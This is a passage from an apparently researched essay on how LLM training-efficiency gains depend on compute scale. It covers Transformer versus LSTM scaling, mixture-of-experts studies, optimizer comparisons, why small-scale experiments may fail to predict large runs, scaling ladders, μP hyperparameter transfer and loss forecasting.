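The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent. The 2.6× apparently includes 2× for mixtures of experts, a figure taken from earlier studies. But at about 10^15 FLOP, the measured gain is the 7.9× reported above, and adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raises it only to 76×.

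Commentators often quote larger totals from earlier versions. The total for the same period was 6,930× in the first version, and the same figure still appears in the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the team works, said in its summary of that version that the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 91 percent of all gains, though that share is for a 2025 budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

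The total of 3,360× is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models. It comes from very few ideas, yet on a logarithmic scale it accounts for most of their estimate. Ho and colleagues may have credited the Transformer with only 7.2× because they fitted one number for all scales. That number is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured in their smallest runs.

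The size of the total depends on which model's compute is the reference. These gains use the Transformer's, so a total of 352× × 3.7×, or about 1,300×, means that an LSTM would need some 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same curves give a gain of roughly 200×. The total also depends on the compute budget. GPT-4, released in 2023, used over a thousand times more compute than the paper's figure for that year. On the published exponents, the scale-dependent gain would be about 15,000× at GPT-4's scale. A single total for "progress since 2012" therefore depends as much on the assumed size of the training run as on the methods.

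### Progress relative to which method?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger model every year, always using the same modern Transformer with a mixture of experts. Relative to an LSTM, the developer's efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models get larger. Relative to an ordinary dense Transformer, the efficiency gain from the same models stays at 2×, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

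*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler example of this. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched in 2018 and changed nothing but scale afterwards, a historical estimate would still show an extra tenfold improvement over seven years, or nearly 40 percent a year.

The compute savings in these examples are real in the sense that an LSTM would need that much more compute to reach the same quality. But nobody in 2025 was choosing between a Transformer and an LSTM. A high rate of progress relative to an old baseline does not guarantee that next year's methods will beat this year's, and that rate may not continue if training compute stops growing.

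### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformers in these experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent in either direction while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP to their measured values. The total, which they had estimated at 22,000×, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Changing the exponents without adjusting the coefficients gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×, but those curves don't match the measured losses, so the first range is more reasonable. The assumed irreducible loss affected the total much less.

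The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001. A bigger concern is that the LSTMs may not have been trained as well as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done very little comparable work on LSTMs. If the settings that suit a small LSTM are wrong for a larger one, the LSTM curve will look too shallow, and the Transformer's advantage will seem to grow faster than it does. Gundlach and colleagues checked some obvious alternatives and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every scale. An LSTM with dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also did worse at the one size they tried.

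However, the experiments may understate the gap between Transformers and LSTMs, because all the models were trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. According to Chen and colleagues, Kaplan's team found in 2020 that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make use of long contexts.

A single exponent may also not describe a curve over so many orders of magnitude. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a curve with a bend to a series of Transformer runs and found an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. Fitting a single exponent gave 0.044 or 0.065, depending on whether the formula included an irreducible loss. Such a bend would not matter if it affected both architectures equally, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to test this.

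Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on translation in which LSTM-Transformer hybrids scaled much like pure Transformers, and work on speech in which Transformers had the steeper curve. The direction of their own result is believable, since the gain more than tripled within the range they measured, but the 352× figure is much less secure.

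The experiments also leave out data, tokenizers, methods that reduce the compute needed for long contexts, and everything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, found it puzzling that the first version of the paper on these experiments seemed to explain the whole historical estimate while omitting so much. The latest version's lower total partly resolves this because it leaves a factor of 6.5 for the missing items, but the uncertainty in the total is far larger than that factor.

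### Mixtures of experts

Mixture of experts is probably the most important of the untested innovations. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low and that the gain grows with compute.

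The first large study of mixture-of-experts models, by Clark and colleagues (2022), reported that their advantage over dense models shrinks as models grow and would eventually disappear. The study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) argue that this explains the result, because a fixed dataset leaves larger models undertrained. They ran over 100 experiments, varying both the amount of data and the size of the experts, which earlier researchers had usually kept fixed. By their fitted law, a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and this ratio exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP.

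Dense and mixture-of-experts models need different ratios of data to parameters, so the amount of training data affects how they compare. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained over 280 models and calculated the best model size and number of training tokens for a given compute budget. With 10^20 FLOP, a dense model should have 1.7 billion parameters and see 9.7 billion tokens, while a model with 32 experts should have 669 million active parameters and see 24.9 billion tokens. Giving both designs the same number of tokens per parameter therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Ludziejewski and colleagues too found that the saving from using mixture of experts rises with the budget and the number of experts.

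Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, reached a similar conclusion at the Chinese company Ant Group. Across over 300 models, they found that the gain over dense models increases as a smaller share of the experts is active and, for any given share, as compute increases. A formula they fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion. This is a valuable test beyond the fitted range, but both models were trained on the same trillion tokens, so the 7× is in effect a ratio of active parameters and does not compare each design at its own best balance of size and data.

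These studies all find that the gain grows, but their estimates of its size differ. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* read lower figures from another set of experiments, which gave each design its own best amount of data. Those gains were about 3× with one parameter in eight active and 6× with one in 32. The 20× estimate deserves the most caution because it rests on a fitted irreducible loss of 0.47, whereas the studies of web text that Gundlach and colleagues list put it between about 1.7 and 2.0. An error in the irreducible loss distorts any comparison at low loss.

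The advantage of mixtures of experts also grows slowly. An increase from 20× to 40× over five orders of magnitude is about 15 percent for each tenfold rise in compute. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold rise, also measured in the newer design's compute. So even if Forethought is right, mixtures of experts depend on scale much more weakly than the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which accounts for most of the 3,360×.

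The gain in FLOP also overstates the practical saving. Every expert takes up memory whether or not it is active, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) notes that a FLOP budget leaves out this memory. Adding experts can keep lowering the loss for a given number of FLOP after it has stopped being the best use of a real cluster.

### Are exponents fixed?

The usual view among researchers is that changes to a Transformer affect only the constants in its scaling law. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theory of why this should be so. They divide the reducible loss into three parts:

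- The part due to incomplete training falls as the cube root of training time, because of the way the network's final step turns scores into probabilities.
- The part due to limited width, the number of dimensions in which the model represents each token, falls in inverse proportion to width. The model has to pack more concepts than it has dimensions, and they interfere.
- The part due to limited depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, which act like repeated estimates whose errors average out.

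Together these imply that the reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6) when developers divide compute well. Better data or a better design would lower the curve without making it steeper, and the gain from one such design to another would stay the same as compute grows.

Published results from three families of models fit this theory reasonably well, but all three are standard Transformers, so they are weak evidence about nonstandard designs. The theory is also compatible with part of what Gundlach and colleagues found. The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla gain grows without any change in the underlying exponents, and the argument about Transformer layers does not apply to LSTMs. A growing gain from mixtures of experts is harder to reconcile with the theory, although *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants.

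Chen and colleagues provide the most direct counter-evidence. They changed the architecture of a standard Transformer and tuned each variant separately, so that poor settings at large scale would not be mistaken for a worse exponent. Their best variant starts training with one copy of its middle layers and later gains more copies, each with its own parameters. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first and benefit from depth only later. This variant was 1.55 times as efficient as a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP. A model of 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest compute in the fit, matched the predicted curve, with a gain of 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. A smaller change, which normalises the signal between blocks and adds back the output of the early layers, gave a gain of 1.25× at 10^20 FLOP, which also grew with scale.

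*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, found a similar pattern in mixtures of experts that run the middle half of their layers twice. The comparison held operations per token, total parameters and the memory needed for long texts nearly equal. Across models of up to 54 billion parameters, the saving in training compute rose from 6.8 to 18 percent as budgets grew, equivalent to a gain of about 1.07× to 1.22×. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that reusing layers did not by itself improve the exponent in their dense models.

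These results make it unlikely that the exponent is strictly fixed for all Transformers, but the differences are small. Chen and colleagues project that their best variant would give a 2.7× gain at 10^25 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run. That would be worthwhile for a frontier developer, but it is far smaller than the gain of hundreds of times that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer.

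## Why a result at small scale may not hold in a large run

Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's growing advantage years after developers had adopted it. A developer choosing between new methods has to decide in advance, usually from experiments that use a tiny fraction of the final run's compute. There is an argument that such experiments cannot always settle the choice:

1. Two methods can change rank as training compute grows.
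2. Small runs do not always reveal which methods will change rank.
3. Developers can therefore judge some methods only in runs near the scale at which they will use them.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) uses a version of this argument to address how governments could check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Scher argues that researchers who have to validate ideas at scale need enough compute to be noticed. This follows from the premises, but it applies only to methods that must be tested at scale. The number of such methods, and the size of the tests they need, depend on why small-scale results fail to carry over.

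### Gains that shrink

Optimizers are the best-documented case. Many papers have proposed a replacement for AdamW and reported that it trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few developers have switched. To find out why, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Most of the models were trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

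Much of the problem was a poorly tuned baseline. Several of the earlier papers ran AdamW with the learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore seem to offer a 2× gain even if it was no better than AdamW. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because different optimizers work best with different settings. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

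Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They measured each optimizer's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to match its final loss, divided by the number it had used. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and Soap, which update a layer's parameters together as a matrix, whereas AdamW scales each parameter's update separately. Their speedup was largest at 130 million parameters, fell to roughly 1.3× in the middle of the range, and was only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion.

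Most of the fall from the advertised 2× therefore has nothing to do with scale. The gains were overstated even at the size where researchers first measured them, and careful small experiments were enough to correct them. Only the decline from 1.4× to 1.1× comes from the increase in scale. The remaining 1.1× saving is measured in tokens, and a matrix-based step can take up to 10 percent longer than an AdamW step, which could cancel it.

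It is less certain that the gain keeps shrinking. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Wen and colleagues trained nothing that large. Their biggest run used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the largest runs of 2026. They took the optimizers' settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from a formula fitted to smaller models, and checked that formula with a full search only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were slightly off, its advantage would seem to shrink faster than it does. Chen and colleagues cite a steady 40 percent advantage for Muon when the settings are right. Kimi K2's developers chose a variant of Muon for their far larger model, which shows some confidence in the method but is not a controlled comparison.

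*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also found that rankings change, but reported more favorable results for the new optimizers. It compared optimizers on language models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with texts of 256 to 32,000 tokens. Rankings changed with the models, texts and subject matter, and no optimizer was best overall. Methods that save memory by heavily compressing the optimizer's records did very well on short texts but much worse on longer ones. Matrix-based methods were the most reliable across architectures and tasks, but needed considerable computation per step.

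Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, likewise considers matrix-based methods a real advance but finds no replacement for AdamW that is twice as efficient in every setting. The survey does include one result well above 1.4×, for AdEMAMix, which was not among the eleven optimizers in the earlier comparison. AdEMAMix keeps both a short and a long memory of past gradients (the signals used to adjust each parameter). A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with it on 101 billion tokens matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion, a gain of nearly 2×. Xu warns against expecting the same gain elsewhere.

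A 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues also ranked AdEMAMix and the optimizer Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues, who found Muon better than Mars, attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues never used batches below 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and both AdEMAMix and Mars work by averaging out noise. Researchers with a few GPUs tend to use small batches, while those with many chips need large batches to keep every chip busy. A small laboratory can therefore get a different ranking from a large one even when their models are the same size.

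### Methods that start out behind

A method can also be worse than the current one in small runs and better in large ones. Suppose its efficiency gain is 0.8× at 10^18 FLOP and 4× at 10^25, and follows a power law in between. The gain then rises fivefold over seven orders of magnitude, or by a factor of about 1.26 for every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute under the current method (FLOP) | Gain from the new method |
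|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.8× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.3× |
| 10^21 | 1.6× |
| 10^22 | 2.0× |
| 10^23 | 2.5× |
| 10^24 | 3.2× |
| 10^25 | 4.0× |

At 10^18 FLOP, the new method needs 25 percent more compute than the current method to reach the same loss, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would reject it. At the top of the table, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a current-method run of 10^25 FLOP, so rejecting it would waste three quarters of that run's compute.

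This mistake is harder to catch than a gain that shrinks with scale. Developers who take only the winners of each small test on to a larger one will notice when a promising method's advantage fades. But they will drop the method in the table before testing it at a scale where it could win. Nobody knows how common such methods are, because researchers have little reason to go back to an idea that failed.

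A developer who tests at several small scales can predict the gain in a large run much better. Runs at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would give gains of 0.8×, 1.0× and 1.3×, and together they use about a ninety-thousandth of the compute of a 10^25 run. If each measured gain has an error of about 10 percent, extending the trend predicts a gain at 10^25 of 4×, give or take a factor of 1.5, which is precise enough to justify keeping the method. So a crossing does not in itself make a frontier-scale test necessary. The prediction fails if the trend bends beyond the measured range, and the developer cannot rule that out from small runs.

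The ranking of optimizers can change with the ratio of training data to parameters, and researchers can find some of these changes by varying the ratio on a small model. In a comparison by Wen and colleagues, Muon performed best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but the matrix-based optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, Soap still beat Muon on a model with 300 million parameters. Developers often train on much more data than the Chinchilla amount, in some cases more than fifty times as much, so a test at the Chinchilla ratio may lead them to choose the wrong optimizer.

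Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, and the loss curves of two optimizers may also cross several times during this period. Stopping a large run early to save money can therefore make the worse optimizer look better. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished models.

### Failures that need a large or long run

Some methods pass every short test and then fail partway through a long run. This can happen simply because the events that cause the failure are rare. If an optimizer triggers a damaging event once every 200,000 steps on average, there is about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one in a test of 5,000 steps, but a run of a million steps should have about five.

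Gradient spikes are one such event. According to Xu, gradients occasionally jump to values orders of magnitude larger than those around them. AdamW is vulnerable because it divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. With a common setting, each new squared gradient has a weight of 0.001 in the average. If a gradient is 100 times its normal size, its square is 10,000 times normal, which raises the average to about 11 times its usual value. Later updates to that parameter shrink to less than a third of their usual size and take a few thousand steps to recover. One remedy is an optimizer called SPAM, which limits the spikes and periodically resets the running averages.

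Numerical errors are also more of a problem in large runs. To save memory and time, developers store many numbers in 16 bits or fewer, so a very small gradient may be rounded to zero and a very large one may exceed the available range. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, notes that AdamW-type updates can become unstable at large scale or low precision if developers neglect numerical details. One such detail is the small constant that AdamW adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. This constant has little effect when gradients are large, but it can change the result when they are small.

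Faults in software and hardware also cause trouble. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Noam Shazeer of Google, one of the Transformer's inventors, said that developers face more problems as runs grow. They can't always tell whether the cause is low-precision arithmetic, the data or something else, because each problem makes the model only slightly worse. Shazeer added that some bugs have no effect, some harm the model and some improve it, and that teams discover a few of these effects only when they first run the code at scale.

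OpenAI ran into an example while training GPT-4.5, a very large model released in 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on a video of the team discussing the run, describes several faults with seemingly unrelated symptoms. When the team voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in the basic summation function of PyTorch, a standard software library. The bug affected code that most users never run, and fixing it cleared up all the symptoms.

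Such a bug has no bearing on whether one training method is better than another. Developers can often repair a fault and continue, and the GPT-4.5 team also made changes during the run that helped more than expected. Instability caused by the method itself, such as an optimizer's inability to recover from loss spikes, is stronger evidence that small-scale results may not hold in a large run. Even then, a longer run of a small model may expose the weakness if it depends on the number of training steps rather than the size of the model.

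### Methods that need a capable model

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each task. A small model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once on about one task in 1,600, leaving nothing to reinforce on the rest. A larger model with a 5 percent chance per attempt will succeed at least once on 96 percent of the tasks. The method might therefore work very well on the large model even though it would seem worthless on the small one.

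OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology in February 2025 that a model cannot learn to reason from scratch. According to Deciphr AI, the team in the GPT-4.5 video also said that better pretraining improves a model's general intelligence and helps it generalise, which supports later work on reasoning. These are general remarks from people who build such models, and they do not show how capable a model has to be for any particular method to work.

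Researchers can give a small model easier tasks, which will show whether the software works and whether the method improves anything. But this may not show which of two methods is better on hard tasks. For instance, a method that is good at working out which step caused a failure could be very valuable on tasks that take hundreds of steps, but would hardly matter on tasks that take three.

This is probably the clearest case in which a cheap experiment on a small model is not useful. The test needs a capable model, but the developer can start from one it has already trained instead of repeating the pretraining for every method it tries. The cost then depends on how much reinforcement learning the comparison takes. A company without access to a strong model is at a disadvantage however many small experiments it can afford.

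### Differences smaller than the noise

Two training runs with the same recipe end at slightly different losses, because their parameters start from different random values and the data may come in a different order. With the exponents used earlier and a reducible loss of 1.0, a 1.2× efficiency gain lowers the loss by about 0.027, a 1.1× gain by 0.014 and a 1.02× gain by 0.003. The last figure equals the smallest improvement that Wen and colleagues accepted when they tuned their optimizers. Gains of 2 percent are still worth having in large numbers, since thirty of them would give a 1.8× gain if they combined perfectly.

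Researchers can repeat runs to distinguish a real difference between two methods from random variation. Suppose the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.005. For a true difference of 0.003 to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 22 runs of each method. That is feasible with small models but not with the largest. Shazeer described tests at the largest scale as "N = 1 experiments", in which experts study a single run and try to work out why it did or didn't go well.

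Noise is a weak reason to run large tests. A large run helps if the method's gain grows with compute enough to stand out from the noise. If the gain stays at 2 percent, the developer will learn less from one large run than from many small ones. But even a gain measured precisely in small runs may not hold in a large one.

Errors in tuning are worse than random variation because repetition does not remove them. If a badly tuned run produces the wrong ranking, repeating it only makes a researcher more confident in that ranking. In the optimizer comparison, small departures from the best learning rate or another important setting often reversed the order of two methods. Doubling Soap's learning rate reduced its lead over Mars.

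Small gains may not show up in benchmark scores at all. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, Muon and an AdamW variant called NAdamW both reached a lower loss than AdamW. But AdamW had the highest average score on ten benchmarks, with 67.15 percent, compared with 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW. The differences are too small to suggest that AdamW was really better. A developer who relied on these scores alone could not have found the 1.1× gain.

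### What developers report

Frontier developers have run many more of these comparisons than they publish, so their accounts are useful, but commentators have sometimes overstated them. Scher cites the 2025 interview with Shazeer and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to support the claim that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. In the passage cited, Dean describes researchers looking for ideas that work at small scale, testing them at medium scale, and then bringing them into larger experiments. This implies that some ideas fail along the way, but Dean does not say how many.

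Asked in the interview how often improvements fail to work well together, Shazeer offered a rough estimate, "It happens 50% of the time." Dean gave the example of a better way to handle video that might interact badly with a change in how the model updates its parameters. Such conflicts can occur at any scale, so the estimate does not measure how often small-scale successes fail in large runs.

Dean and Shazeer also defended small experiments on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dean said it is very helpful to try 100,000 ideas on a problem a thousandth of the full size and then scale up the promising ones. Shazeer said everyone seems to want to run their experiment at maximum scale, and called this "a human problem". They would have little reason to say this if small tests were usually misleading.

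The testimony about GPT-4.5 comes closer to a report of failed transfer. In the notes by Deciphr AI, a team member says that one of the more surprising findings was how different aspects of the work "scaled". The notes don't name the speaker, who may have been Alex Paino, the run's machine-learning lead. The remark suggests that some components gained more from scale than the team had predicted and others less, despite a year of preparation that included large trial runs. In it, the speaker doesn't name the components or say whether any became harmful.

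Hamamoto (2026) writes in *Behind GPT-4.5* that promising small-scale results often disappear or reverse at large scale, though this is the column's summary of the video and not a quotation from OpenAI. The column also reports that OpenAI's team started from a configuration it knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time, and checked that each still helped as the runs grew. These preparations are better evidence, because a company would hardly have paid for them if it completely trusted its small experiments.

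A 2025 study by Barnett, which Scher summarises, gives the most relevant figure for the share of methods that need large tests. Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop the innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had taken less than the capacity of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. This is a millionth of the compute of the largest runs of 2026, so researchers can evidently develop some useful methods without an enormous cluster.

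Barnett's figure measures the compute used to develop an innovation, which can be much less than the compute needed to establish its value in a large model. Meta and DeepSeek may have repeated the tests at larger scale before they adopted the methods. The sample also includes only methods that worked well enough to go into a released model, so it leaves out those that succeeded in small runs and then failed in larger ones, and any that researchers abandoned too early. But the innovations in the half that used more compute may not have needed anything close to a frontier run, since using sixteen GPUs would have been enough to put a method in that group.

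## How developers test methods before a large run, and what it costs

Developers choose the methods for a large run by testing them on larger and larger models. Even a fairly lean version of this process can cost almost as much as the final run.

### The ladder of test runs

Details differ between companies, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. Researchers try many changes to the current recipe in small runs.
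2. They repeat the changes that helped at several larger sizes, which together form a scaling ladder.
3. They fit one scaling law to the runs with a change and another to the runs without it, then extend both curves to the size of the final run.
4. They combine the surviving changes in one or more large rehearsals, or "derisking runs", which also test the software and hardware.
5. They start the final run and check its loss against the predicted curve.

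Suppose a developer begins with 200 ideas and keeps a tenth of them after the small tests and a quarter after the medium ones:

| Stage | Ideas tested | Size of each run, relative to the final run | Cost, in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 1/1,000 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 20 | 1/100 | 0.2 |
| Large | 5 | 1/10 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

Testing all 200 ideas at a tenth of full size would have taken as much compute as 20 final runs, so the ladder saves a lot of it. But the large tests still use a lot of compute. If the final run takes 10^27 FLOP, each large test takes 10^26, about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

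This budget covers only one run per test. Running the current recipe once at each size for comparison adds 0.11 of the final run's compute. If researchers try four learning rates for each of the 200 small tests, the compute for that stage rises from 0.2 to 0.8 of a final run. They could save most of this by starting with even smaller models, since 200 tests at 1/100,000 of full size use only 0.002 of a final run's compute. It is much harder to reduce the compute used by the five large tests.

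A large test should be expected to save at least as much compute as it uses. A method with a 1.2× efficiency gain lets the final run reach the same performance with a sixth less compute. If the test uses a tenth of the final run's compute, the method needs at least a 60 percent chance of working for the expected savings in that run to match the compute used, although the developer may also use the method in later models. A 1.02× gain saves about 2 percent, a fifth of what the test uses, so it makes sense to test small improvements like this together.

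Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a ladder. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, which Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company tested every change on each tier of the ladder, fitted a curve to the results, and bundled changes into the next-largest tier. If a bundle does worse than expected, researchers don't know which change is responsible. They may have to remove the changes one at a time and retrain, which uses up some of what bundling saved.

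### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A developer can learn from a small model only if the large one will also have good settings. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate and weight decay. Researchers usually find good values by trying many combinations, which is affordable for a small model but not for a frontier model. Using the small model's values unchanged doesn't work well either, because the best learning rate depends on the model's width.

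This is because each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer below. AdamW changes every weight by about the same amount per step, whatever the width, and many of these changes push the sum in the same direction. In a layer 16 times as wide, one step therefore changes the output about 16 times as much, unless the developer lowers the learning rate.

The best-known set of rules for making such adjustments is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It aims to keep the signals, gradients and updates in each layer about the same size as the model gets wider. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give a simplified version for AdamW. If the large model is m times as wide as the small one, the developer:

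- divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by m
- divides the variance of their random starting weights by m
- multiplies their weight decay by m
- divides the output of the last layer by m
- leaves the learning rates of the first and last layers alone.

For example, if the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.008 at a width of 512, it should be 0.0005 at a width of 8,192. Another rule halves each layer's contribution to the running signal when the number of layers doubles.

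*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the approach on a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, using settings tuned on a model with 40 million. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. The resulting model performed better overall than the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and about as well as the 13-billion-parameter version. It also encoded word positions differently from the original GPT-3, so tuning may not explain the whole improvement. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.0 percent without being shown examples, compared with 66.7 percent for a rerun with the original settings. On one version of LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, it scored 74.7 percent, below the rerun's 77.1.

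Lavie and colleagues list several limitations of μP. It sometimes misses the best settings for the large model. The small model can't be too small, though a width of about 500 is often enough. It also has to train on the same dataset as the large model, which usually means far more data than is efficient for its size. Because of this last condition, small tests use more compute than you would expect from their parameter counts. Training a model with a hundredth of the parameters on the same number of tokens takes a hundredth of the compute, but also cutting the tokens to a hundredth would reduce the compute to a ten-thousandth.

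Researchers have tried to relax that condition. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) gives rules for adjusting settings when the width, depth, batch size or length of training changes. It confirms that the best settings for a short run need adjusting for a longer one. Developers can also measure how the best settings change across several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, as Wen and colleagues did for their largest optimizer tests.

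Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models need more tuning than large ones. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. The scaling law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference by comparison.

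Good settings are also rarer for small models. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher would have to try about 28 combinations at the smaller size and 7 at the larger for a 90 percent chance of finding one this good. Even this standard is loose, because at four characters per token it allows a gap of nearly 0.3 nats per token, far more than most new methods reduce the loss.

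A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs at that size cost a few hundred dollars. Some past small tests probably failed because of poor tuning. To show what careful tests can do, Lourie and colleagues re-examined whether to normalise the signal before or after each block, a question that took the field years to settle. The results from their small models correctly favoured normalising before the block as size increased. But Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss itself, and they recommend using such experiments mainly to understand how a method behaves as it scales.

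### Predicting the loss of a large run

The best-known forecast of a large run is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. It fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

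This forecast was for a recipe OpenAI had already chosen. It gave the team confidence in the run and a baseline for spotting faults, but it did not compare two methods. To compare methods, a developer needs a ladder for each one and forecasts accurate enough to tell them apart.

Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Universal scaling law* (2026) forecast its loss across a 130-fold increase in compute, using a ladder of five smaller models with roughly 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters. The forecast was off by 0.34 percent on average and by less than 0.3 percent at the end of training. However, the fit also included three early checkpoints from MAI-Base-2 itself, so the forecast was not based on small models alone.

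An error of 0.3 percent seems tiny, but most of the loss is irreducible. Microsoft's own fitted law for these models is:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(-0.177)

At 10^25 FLOP, for example, this gives a loss of 0.822, of which only 0.126 is reducible. An error of 0.3 percent is about 0.0025, or 2 percent of the reducible loss. Lowering the loss by that much would take about 12 percent more compute. A forecast with this accuracy could distinguish a 1.4× efficiency gain from no gain, but would be of little use for detecting a 1.1× gain. Comparing two methods on the same ladder may be more accurate, because some errors shift both curves in the same direction.

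*ArchSpace* (2026) reports similar accuracy for formulas that include the learning rate and batch size. The researchers fitted the formulas to two series of small models, based on the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 designs. They then fixed the constants and trained models with larger budgets. Every prediction was within 0.5 percent of the measured loss, with an average error of 0.32 percent.

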